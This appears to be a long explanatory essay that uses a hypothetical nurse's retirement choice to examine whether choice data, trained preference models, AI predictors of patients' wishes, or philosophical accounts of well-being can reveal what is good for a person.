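Suppose the hospital's rostering system has often let Marta pick between two shifts. It offered her an early shift or a late one 20 times, and she took the early one 15 times, which is odds of 3 to 1. It offered her a late shift or a night shift 20 times, and she took the late one 16 times, or 4 to 1. The commonest kind of preference model gives every option a score and assumes that

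probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

This makes the gap between two scores equal to the natural logarithm of the odds. If the night shift scores 0, the late shift scores ln 4, or 1.39, and the early shift scores ln 3 more, for a total of 2.48. The system has never asked Marta to choose between an early shift and a night shift, but the model predicts she would take the early one at odds of 12 to 1, or about 92 times in 100.

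Money can go on the same scale. If an extra $30 for the late shift makes Marta take early and late shifts equally often, then $30 is worth 1.10 points, and about $68 would make the night shift as attractive as the early one. A model could in principle put a dollar value on living next door to her sister in the same way, but only if she faced that choice a few dozen times. She will face it once, so an analyst would have to use other people's choices or her answers to hypothetical offers.

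Even 20 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's preferences. Someone who takes the early shift 60 percent of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of taking it at least 15 times out of 20. Still, a short record can help predict a person's other choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes simple models fitted to 20 of one person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. At best, they correctly predicted 82 percent of that person's other decisions, or 76 percent when people could also decline to choose. Showing the same 20 decisions to language models hardly improved their predictions. Some of the simple models' accuracy presumably came from cases on which almost everyone agrees.

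### From choosing to being better off

The scores predict what Marta will pick. To give advice, a planner has to assume as well that whatever makes her likelier to pick something also makes her life better. It helps to write the score as a sum:

score = how good the option is for her + everything else that moves the choice

A model fitted to choices estimates only the combined effect of a person's motives. Suppose Marta's ward rang her 40 times to offer an extra shift, she said yes 32 times, and by the next morning she had swapped 24 of those shifts away. A model fitted to her answers on the phone puts the odds of her taking an extra shift at 4 to 1 in favour (log-odds of +1.39), while a model fitted to the shifts she kept puts them at 4 to 1 against (−1.39). Both describe her behaviour correctly. She may have said yes out of guilt, or she may have swapped the shifts out of laziness, and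 the counts are the same either way.

Social media companies face this problem because they rank posts largely by predicted clicks, replies and viewing time. In "The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan used a mathematical model to show that people may stay longer on a platform because they value it more or because they find it more tempting. A change that lengthens visits can therefore leave users worse off.

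Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for each user with the latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the users about both ("Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media", 2025). Among political posts, 62 percent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the latest posts. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the latest ones. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's picks overall, so their clicks contained some information about what they wanted.

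People may tell a researcher that they want serious news because it sounds better, so a survey answer isn't necessarily their truer preference. Letting people live with the alternative gives stronger evidence. In "The Welfare Effects of Social Media" (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that a typical Facebook user wanted about $100 to give it up for four weeks. They paid a randomly chosen group to do so. Those users gained about an hour a day, reported slightly higher well-being than the others, and used Facebook less after the experiment. A model fitted to the $100 would have been wrong about what was good for them, or at least overstated Facebook's value to them. But the improvement was small and an average, so many people may have been right to want the money.

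### What a trained model learns that written criteria leave out

If clicks mislead, the benefits office could ask nurses to write down what makes a retirement go well and score each plan against the list. The experiment in which women gave reasons for choosing a poster suggests that such a list would leave something out, but it was too small to measure how much.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures preferences about texts, using 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from what happened to each text, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, an editor put a story on the homepage or readers upvoted a joke, rather than from ratings requested for the study. The paper sets up 42 tasks in which a method has to predict these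 outcomes.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting outcomes. The first used programs to check what a computer can verify, such as whether a change to some code makes a failing test pass. The second used a language model to score each text on written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud". The third, the full model, was a language model trained directly on the texts and their outcomes, so that it could learn patterns nobody had described.

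The full model beat the written criteria on nearly every task. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, a method's score was the chance that it ranked a popular story above an unpopular one, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight criteria scored 0.607 and 144 scored 0.665, and Spangher and colleagues estimated that adding more would not raise the score above 0.668. The full model scored 0.792. The 144 criteria therefore achieved 57 percent of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Some of the full model's lead came from clues unrelated to quality. Correcting for these lowered its score, but the researchers estimated that it never fell below 0.73.

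On average, written criteria captured at least 85 percent of what the full model could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. Jokes were easier to explain than the researchers had expected. On a large joke forum, the criteria captured about 85 percent, and misdirection was one of the strongest. Programs alone captured much less, as little as 13 percent on some tasks.

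The gap between the full model and the criteria remained when Spangher and colleagues added more criteria, reworded them, used stronger language models to apply them, and combined the scores in other ways. Two people also read the texts on which the full model and the criteria differed most. They could name features that many of these texts shared, such as novelty, clarity or a twist at the end, but turning these observations into criteria closed little of the gap. The criteria may still have been poor, since no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor might have done better than a language model working from examples.

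The difference affects which response a system chooses. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top-ranked response under the written criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. Under the full model, it was a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each one's top choice ranked about tenth of 22 under the other. A chatbot trained on the criteria alone would write scenes with a lot of escalation.

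The full model therefore learned some of what people can't state, but what it learned is a group's taste. Spangher and colleagues set out their analysis as an equation, which in words is

preference = what programs can check + what criteria can state + what only the full model picks up + noise and personal preference

The last term combines personal preference with noise. If 3,000 readers upvote a horror story, the model learns that people like it, and the dislike of a reader who can't bear horror is counted as error. Separating her taste from the noise would require records of who judged what, which the researchers had only for peer review. They also say they haven't shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it.

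Even a group's taste depends on how one measures it. Citations measure attention, much as clicks do, and the criteria that predict which papers academics cite agree only moderately with those that predict which papers they give prizes to (rank correlation 0.47).

### Patients who can't answer

Medicine has tested predictions of a person's wishes more directly than any other field, because doctors sometimes have to make them. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which between a quarter and a third of hospital patients couldn't make an important decision when it was due. Many such patients have left no written instructions, so doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted.

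*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed the studies in which researchers gave patients and relatives the same hypothetical situations and compared their answers. The relatives predicted the patient's answer correctly about 68 percent of the time. They often assumed that the patient wanted what they would want, but they may still predict better than doctors.

Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over, whose partners also took the survey, what their partners wanted at the end of life. Between 35 and 81 percent answered each question correctly, though more than 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On three questions about treatment, they got an average of 1.9 right.

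That result is worse than it sounds, because people's answers to these questions are lopsided. In the same survey, 94.6 percent would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely ever to regain their faculties, 63.3 percent would want resuscitation in their current health, and 59.1 percent would accept sedation to escape unbearable symptoms. A stranger who always gave the majority's answer would get 2.2 of the three right on average. Partners could also say that they didn't know, which explains some of the difference, but even so, decades of marriage gave them no visible advantage over that stranger.

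Models predict preferences about as well as the stranger does. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the same international survey, and its best model was right 70.6 percent of the time. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, gave GPT-4 a patient's answers to 28 questions, each a choice between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on daily life and cost. GPT-4 then predicted the patient's answers to 20 more questions and was right 70.5 percent of the time.

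| Who predicts | Right answers | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives | about 68% | Imaginary situations, studies from 1966 to 2005 |
| Swiss partners | 63% | Three treatment questions |
| A stranger giving the majority's answer | 72% | The same three questions |
| Machine-learning model | up to 70.6% | Swiss survey data |
| GPT-4 with 28 earlier answers | 70.5% | 50 synthetic patients |

The rows come from different questions, so differences of a few points between them aren't meaningful. GPT-4's result is also weaker than it looks. Cheng and colleagues tested it on artificial patients, whose answers they generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a follow-up by researchers at Duke University, describes the 70 percent as a result for patients with similar preferences. It says it remained unclear whether such models could predict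 individuals who differ, which is what a doctor with an unusual patient needs.

### Unhelpful or unnecessary

In 2024 the philosopher Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a more personal tool, a language model trained further on a patient's own emails, posts and medical records. It would be, in effect, a digital twin to consult about treatment.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a model trained on a patient's records to predict her preferences can't work as intended. If the records contain evidence of what she wanted, her family and doctors should read it themselves, because training a model on it loses when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model will still answer fluently by drawing on what people in general say, and nobody will be able to tell that the answer isn't based on evidence about her.

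Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and faces complete paralysis. A month earlier, Alice had written to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine. A model that predicts she would refuse life support adds nothing to that message. In another version of the case, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support, and wrote about it often. Recently she told a friend she had doubts, but told her family the opposite because she feared their judgement. A model trained on all of this will probably repeat the view she expressed most often.

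Marchegiani would build a search tool that finds what Alice wrote about the subject, both for and against it, and quotes it word for word with dates and sources. She accepts that this exposes more of a patient's private life than a prediction would.

A month earlier, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) had answered previous critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They point out that certainty is too high a standard, since relatives don't reach it either, and some patients have no relatives. A model's output can also include reasons for its prediction, such as an email in which a man said that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. Marchegiani would reply that nobody can reliably trace such a model's answer to its source, so someone would have to look for the email anyway.

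Marchegiani's argument is convincing about Alice's message, but it gives too little attention to records that contain many weak clues and no clear statement. A patient may never have mentioned life support but have refused two operations, hated being nursed after a fall, and given up driving before anyone asked her to. A search tool could show the family all of this, but statistical rules use weak clues more consistently than people do. Marchegiani could object that linking the clues to a decision relies on patterns in other people's wishes, and so doesn't respect the patient as an individual. But a sister who reasons from the same clues also relies on her general knowledge of people.

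Experiments can partly settle the disagreement. In the standard test, which Earp and colleagues describe, researchers ask people who can still make their own decisions what they would choose in imaginary situations, then compare their answers with predictions by a model and by their relatives. The comparison should also include the stranger with the table of percentages. If a model with ten years of someone's emails can't predict their choices better than that stranger, Marchegiani is right that it is unhelpful.

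### Wishes that change

All these tests treat the answer a person gives on one day as correct. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or wishes at least once. Among the better studies, each additional interview was associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

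Noise alone would produce some of these changes. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 85 percent of the time. After two interviews, there is a 26 percent chance that she will seem to have changed her mind, and after five, a 56 percent chance, even though her preference hasn't changed. But Murali and colleagues also found patterns that noise doesn't explain. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home, and in one study patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment.

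Healthier people's preferences seem steadier. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans and found that 700, about one in eight, changed their preferences about limiting treatment at some point in eight years. Some wishes are also more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an illness. At least 80 percent gave a stable rating to each of five wishes, such as being comfortable and staying independent, but only 61 percent did so for extending life, the wish a doctor most needs to know about before switching off a ventilator.

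This limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a quarter of patients would answer differently by the time the decision comes, a perfect record of their earlier answers would match their present wishes only 75 percent of the time. Seventy percent may then be quite close to the best possible accuracy. A search tool like Marchegiani's can also turn up a sincere message that no longer reflects the patient's wishes, though the family would at least see the date.

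### What data could capture of Collins's three kinds

Relational tacit knowledge, which people could state but haven't, is the easiest kind to capture from data. Alice's message to her friend is an example, and a search tool can find it. Funer and Hempeler think it is better to get people to state such things deliberately while they can. They argue that a written instruction is the patient's own decision, whereas even a very accurate prediction is only evidence about her. They want digital tools that help people write and revise instructions. Earp and colleagues report that two of their commentators suggest combining the approaches by having the model draft the instructions and the person correct them. This would suit Marta well, since she is awake and can tell the office which parts of its draft are wrong.

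Text captures little somatic tacit knowledge, the kind held in the body. Some of Earp's critics object that patients also express wishes through gestures and facial expressions, which emails leave out. He and his colleagues answer that newer models can also learn from sound and video. Step counts and sickness records would be a better source on Marta's tired legs, but a model would still need her occasional reports of how tired she felt, and it wouldn't capture how much she minds.

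Trained models have done best with collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group's practices. Spangher and colleagues found that the gap between the full model and the written criteria tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. They think this fits Collins's account, though they didn't test it directly. Collins doubted that machines could acquire this knowledge, but enough records of social life now seem able to replace some of the experience of taking part. A forum with millions of votes has enough records, but Marta's ward has perhaps thirty nurses and no votes to learn from. If a model learned how the last ten nurses left, the staff who set the ward's tone might have moved on by the time she used it.

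Marta's ranking of her own ends doesn't fit any of the three very well. It isn't the ward's knowledge or bodily knowledge, and she may be unable to state it because she hasn't settled it yet.

### Models that change what they measure

A preference model can also influence the choices it later learns from. Suppose the hospital's model marks 50 of 100 nurses as likely to accept early retirement, and it is no better than chance. The office phones those 50 and writes to the rest. If a phone call persuades 40 percent of nurses and a letter only 20 percent, 20 of the marked nurses accept and 10 of the others. Next year's data will show that the marked nurses were twice as likely to accept, so the model will seem to predict fairly well, even though the phone calls caused the difference.

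Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) describe a deadlier version of this pattern in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*. Doctors withdraw treatment they judge hopeless, the patients die, and the deaths go into the data as evidence that such cases are hopeless. An AI that learns from those records could make the pattern worse.

In these cases the model distorts the record of what people want, but a model may also change their preferences. Micah Carroll and colleagues argue in "Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems" (2022) that a system trained to keep people engaged over a long period has an incentive to shift their preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. Their experiments used simulated users, so they show that the incentive exists but not how strongly it affects real users.

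Asking people about their preferences can change them. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment with 183 members of Dutch choirs and music associations. After reading or watching stories about different places to die, they became more negative about dying at home and more positive about hospices. Those who watched videos also became more positive about nursing homes. The stories may have informed them or only affected them emotionally, and we can't tell which from their answers alone.

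The hospital could detect the first problem by choosing some nurses at random and treating them all alike, whatever its model predicted. If the nurses the model had marked accepted no more often than the others in that group, the model had predicted only whom the office would ring. This check can't be done on Marta alone. If the office shows her a film about happy retired nurses and she then signs, it can't tell from her one signature whether the film helped her see what she wanted or persuaded her to sign.

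## Whether the answer exists before the person has lived it

Asking whether the film showed Marta what she wanted or talked her into it assumes that she wanted something definite before she saw it, and perhaps she didn't. She has never had to rank the ward against her sister, and if she has no ranking yet, the benefits office won't find one in her phone records or anywhere else. This kind of argument is the strongest reason to think that no data could tell a planner what is good for someone, because a cleverer planner with more records would have the same problem.

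### Buchanan's all-knowing designer

Defenders of markets often say that a market produces the result an all-knowing mind would have designed. In *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), the economist James Buchanan objected that this assumes people already have complete preferences, so that a market only saves a planner the trouble of collecting them, much as Hayek had argued in 1945. Buchanan held that people "do not know until they enter the process" what they will choose, and that the preferences economists later ascribe to them come out of the choosing. He concluded that even an omniscient designer could not know the result beforehand, unless people have no free will.

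His note is about markets. As an argument about Marta's good, it would run like this:

1. Which option is better for Marta depends on which one she prefers.
2. She has no preference between them until she chooses.
3. Nobody can know what a preference will be before it exists.
4. So until she chooses, nobody can know which option is better for her.

Buchanan doesn't state Premise 1. It belongs to desire theories of well-being, and a hedonist would reject it. The argument also implies that Marta knows no more than the office does, since neither can know a fact that doesn't exist yet.

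### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists have tested something close to premise 2. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic thinks the evidence favours the view that people form their preferences when they are asked to judge or choose, rather than reporting preferences they already had.

Some of that evidence comes from the floor of a Las Vegas casino, where Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one, in chips worth 25 cents:

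| Bet | Chance of winning | Winnings | Loss otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price they would sell each bet for, 88 percent put the higher price on the long shot, including 87 percent of those who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that people look mainly at the odds when they choose, but when they set a price they start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments meant to discredit the finding, but they found the same reversals.

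A later experiment offered people a choice more like a pension, between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. When they chose, 74 percent took the earlier payment, but when they said how much immediate cash each payment was worth to them, 75 percent gave the later one the higher figure. The hospital's offer has the same form. If the office asked Marta which option she would rather have, and also what lump sum she would accept in place of each, it might well get opposite answers.

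It is less clear how deep this instability goes. Two teams eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same choices repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistency. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to where they had started within a week, and in another experiment within 15 minutes, so people had something steadier to return to. And as Sugden's criticism of hidden preferences implies, reversals show that people's answers change but not what, if anything, lies underneath. The experiments make it likely that Marta has no fixed rate of exchange between money now and money later, but they give little reason to doubt that she wants to be useful and wants her sister to be all right.

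Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory, in which they argue that people who design such surveys should work as architects building a defensible answer, not as archaeologists uncovering one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a less comfortable lesson for medicine, that a doctor who explains the options is helping to form the patient's preferences and has to do so knowingly, without dominating the patient. Someone at the benefits office has to write the letter, and that person is in the same position as the doctor.

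### Finding the right word for it

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), the philosopher Charles Taylor calls man a "self-interpreting animal" and argues that what things mean to a person is partly made up of how she interprets them. He applied this to desires in "What is Human Agency?", which *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* identifies as his only text wholly about strong evaluation, meaning judging whether a desire is worthy or base, and not only how strong it is. He thought that putting such a judgement into words changes it. If a man who has fought his overeating as a matter of dignity comes to see it as a trade between pleasures, his struggle changes.

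Suppose Marta feels guilty about retiring because she thinks of it as deserting her ward. Then a porter remarks that she trained half the nurses there, and she starts to see leaving as handing the ward over to them. Her guilt lifts, and she has less reason to stay. A survey that recorded her guilt before the porter's remark would have been accurate at the time.

Taylor thinks a description of a person's concerns can be wrong, because people deceive themselves and a good description is faithful to something that was already there, though confused. This supports only a weaker version of premise 2, in which Marta's concern is vague at first and her words make it definite within limits. Her sister might notice that Marta says "handing over" when she wants to stop feeling bad. To that extent, an outsider can know something about Marta's concerns before Marta does.

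### Options on a par

Ruth Chang's argument is about reasons, and it would hold even if people's choices were always consistent. In *Hard Choices* (2017) she asks what makes it hard to choose between two careers or two places to live, and argues that the difficulty isn't always due to ignorance. In her first example, someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, yet the pie with cream still isn't tastier than the sorbet. If the pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, adding cream would have made the pie tastier than the sorbet. So neither is better, and they aren't equal either. Chang says they are on a par, meaning that they are in the same neighbourhood of value overall but very different in kind.

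If the hospital added $50 a month to its offer, the offer would improve, but Marta might still not find it better than staying.

Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can put her will behind some feature of one of them, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. If Marta commits herself to her sister, retiring may become what she has most reason to do, although it wasn't before. The promise Marta has already made is a reason the office could learn about by asking. Unlike that promise, a commitment doesn't depend on anyone else's accepting it, and she could withdraw it the next day. Marta could also drift, and sign because that is easiest. Chang counts drifting as rational too, and says that many people end up in law school that way.

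But Marta's indifference to the $50 doesn't prove that her options are on a par. Someone who lifts two suitcases may be unable to tell which is heavier, even after slipping a paperback into one of them, although one is in fact heavier. Chang answers this objection with the desserts, where the taster is the authority on how they taste to her now. Chang then extends the conclusion to larger choices, where people can be certain enough for practical purposes. Marta has no such authority over how next year will be, so she may just not know which option is better.

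One could also ask why a commitment is better than tossing a coin and calling the result a reason, if nothing made her sister worthier of the commitment than the ward. Chang would answer that people make themselves who they are by what they commit to in such cases. That is plausible for a life's work but less so for a hairstyle, another of her examples.

If she is right about Marta, the office could have every fact and correctly report that the two options are on a par, and the matter would still be open until Marta did something to settle it.

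### Experiences that nobody can know beforehand

L. A. Paul's argument starts from a different problem than these, though it is often confused with them. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you ask recommends it and says you have to become one to understand. Her real-life example is having a first child. Such an experience teaches people what it is like, which no description could have done, just as no description can convey light blue to someone who has never seen colour. It also changes what they care about. People therefore cannot make the choice by comparing what the two lives would be like.

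Marta's inability to imagine retirement doesn't imply that the answer doesn't exist. Retirement may have a definite character for her, and people who have retired know something about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* collects replies that build on this point. In one, a mystery box gives everyone who looks into it a good experience they can't describe, so it would be sensible to look. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling already has evidence about parenthood.

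Sarah Moss is more cautious about other people's reports. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural say so. A woman who may decline one can't conclude that her own chance is a half. Similarly, Marta can't apply an average for retired nurses to herself unless she knows that she isn't one of the exceptions.

Paul's reply to the mystery box is that someone who relies on other people's ratings is no longer choosing by what the experience would be like for her. Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the experience is like and who one will become. Marta could answer that today, but she might very much want to find out who she is without the ward and still be miserable when she does.

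Retirement is probably a mild case. Marta has spent six weeks at home, and after thirty years of nursing, living beside someone who needs help wouldn't be wholly new to her. *Transformative Experience* (Crockett, 2026) mentions that people who change in this way may lose their sense of what life was like before. If so, a nurse five years into retirement would be a poorer judge of the ward than Mill's test assumes, which counts against relying on former colleagues. Crockett adds that researchers find these experiences hard to study because they can rarely produce them on demand.

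The change in what a person cares about does threaten to leave nothing to know. The philosopher Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, discusses cases in which the life a person chooses decides which life she then prefers. Suppose the office could predict, without error, how Marta would rate both lives out of 10 after two years in either of them:

| Who is rating | Working life | Retired life |
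|---|---|---|
| Marta after two more years on the ward | 8 | 6 |
| Marta after two years of retirement | 6 | 8 |

She will be glad of whichever life she chooses, or would regret it if the numbers were reversed. Even with the office's perfect information, preferences alone don't determine which life is better for her. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would combine the judgements of a person's past, present and future selves, rather as a society combines its members' wishes. If the two Martas in the table have equal weight, each life gets 14 points. Paul objects that this method treats one's future self as a third party.

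### What a fully informed Marta would want

According to the informed version of the desire theory, also called the full-information account, the answer to Marta's question depends on what an ideally informed version of her, who knew both lives, would advise. Her question would then have an answer before she chooses.

Connie Rosati raised two objections in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. First, an adviser who fully understood every life would need emotional capacities that the person lacks, so the person might not care what the adviser wanted for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order chocolate pie because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Second, Rosati doubted that such an adviser could exist. The adviser would have to appreciate from within both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness,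 and anyone changeable enough to do that would have no character left on which to base a preference.

David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also thinks the approach is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that outlines his argument, describes two ways the adviser might learn about the lives. The adviser could live them one after another and remember them all, but a Marta who had already retired five times would not feel the relief of the first free Monday. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but then Marta would give a separate verdict at the end of each life, and somebody would still have to compare the verdicts.

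These objections are strongest against an adviser who knows everything and never errs. The forum post points out that Sobel seems to require an infallible judge, which nobody requires of ordinary judgements about lives. Norlin says Rosati might accept a standard on which the person knows all she is capable of knowing. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments Rosati gives for the claim that a person's good must be something she can care about, and concludes that none succeeds.

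Marta could come fairly close to meeting the modest standard by talking to ten retired nurses and spending a month at her sister's. But if a wet February there would turn her against the move and a fine June would persuade her, the standard gives no single answer for her.

The post also quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who asks why a person's wishes should have to be well informed. People change the battery in a watch so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If wanting something makes it good for Marta, it is odd to insist that she be well informed first, because whatever she wanted would be right. If her informed wishes are valuable because they are more likely to be correct, then something was good for her before she wished for it.

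### Accounts on which the facts come first

Richard Kraut thinks at least part of the answer exists before the person has lived it. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007) he argues that people flourish, like other living things, by developing and using their natural powers, which for us include thinking, feeling, moving about and living with others. Wanting something doesn't make it good for them. If he is right, premise 1 of the argument fails, and an outsider could know quite a lot about what is good for someone. If Marta retired and saw nobody for a year, her doctor would have good reason to think her life was going badly, whatever she preferred.

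Kraut's account helps less with her actual choice. On the ward she uses her skill, her patience and her ability to read people, and she would use much the same powers if she lived next door to her sister. Both lives meet the account's standard, and a general account of human flourishing doesn't obviously rank one above the other.

Daniel Haybron gives a more personal account in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* (2008). He argues that part of a person's well-being lies in fulfilling her emotional nature, which means living in ways that make her happy as the particular person she is. People have different emotional natures and can be wrong about their own. Haybron doubts that they always know even how happy they are. Marta's restlessness in the third week at home and her laughter on Thursdays are both evidence about her nature. The facts about her nature already exist, and her sister may see some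 of them more clearly than she does.

Haybron's account might therefore settle the question Kraut's leaves open, but only if one of the two lives suits her nature better than the other and retirement wouldn't change that nature much. The office couldn't check either condition from its files, though it might start by asking her when she was last restless.

### Predicting a choice that she hasn't made

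Suppose that Marta's good does depend on a preference she has yet to form. Premise 3 is still false as it stands. Tomorrow's rain doesn't exist today, but forecasters often know that it is coming. A regular at the ballpark may be able to predict the third umpire's call, even if the pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it. Lichtenstein and Slovic correctly predicted that people would choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and they designed the bets to bring this out. Their result is the best evidence that preferences form on the spot, and it is also evidence that an outsider can foresee how they will form.

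Buchanan's appeal to free will doesn't justify the premise. Marta is free to steal morphine from the ward, but everyone who works with her knows she won't. His conclusion is easier to defend for a whole market, where each choice depends on many others. Someone who predicts each of ten linked choices with 90 percent accuracy gets all ten right only about 35 percent of the time, and Buchanan's designer would have to predict millions, while the office is dealing with one nurse and one letter. Models of individual people still do badly on questions unlike any in their data, but better data could reduce that problem.

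If Marta's answer depends on how the office asks, a perfect model will predict that she picks the early pension when she has to choose between the two, and values the later one more when she has to name a price for each. Both predictions would be correct, but the office could not tell from them which question to ask.

The office would also have to decide whether to tell Marta its forecast. She might be unsure enough to follow it, and the forecast would then cause its own success, as the hospital's phone calls did for its model. Or she might resent it and do the opposite. A prediction that holds only if she never hears it is useless as advice, though it could help someone arrange the form so that she signed.

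On Chang's view, there is a further loss if the office acts before Marta has committed herself to her sister. Wedding guests may be certain that both people will say yes, but the couple aren't married until they say it. The office might also foresee Marta's commitment. If it enrolled her for early retirement because of that prediction, she would get the same pension and the same front door without having made the commitment that was supposed to give her the reason. A hedonist would see no loss unless she felt worse for it.

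Drifting is probably easier to predict than committing, because people who drift follow the default, as American workers did when their employers signed them up for a pension. A model that was very good at forecasting which nurses retire might mostly be detecting who lets a form lapse. The office could ask its retired nurses whether they had decided to retire or had let it happen, and how things had gone since. If those who had decided were doing better on the same pension, deciding might have helped them, or they might have had better reasons to retire in the first place. To tell which, the office would have to ask nurses for their reasons before they left.
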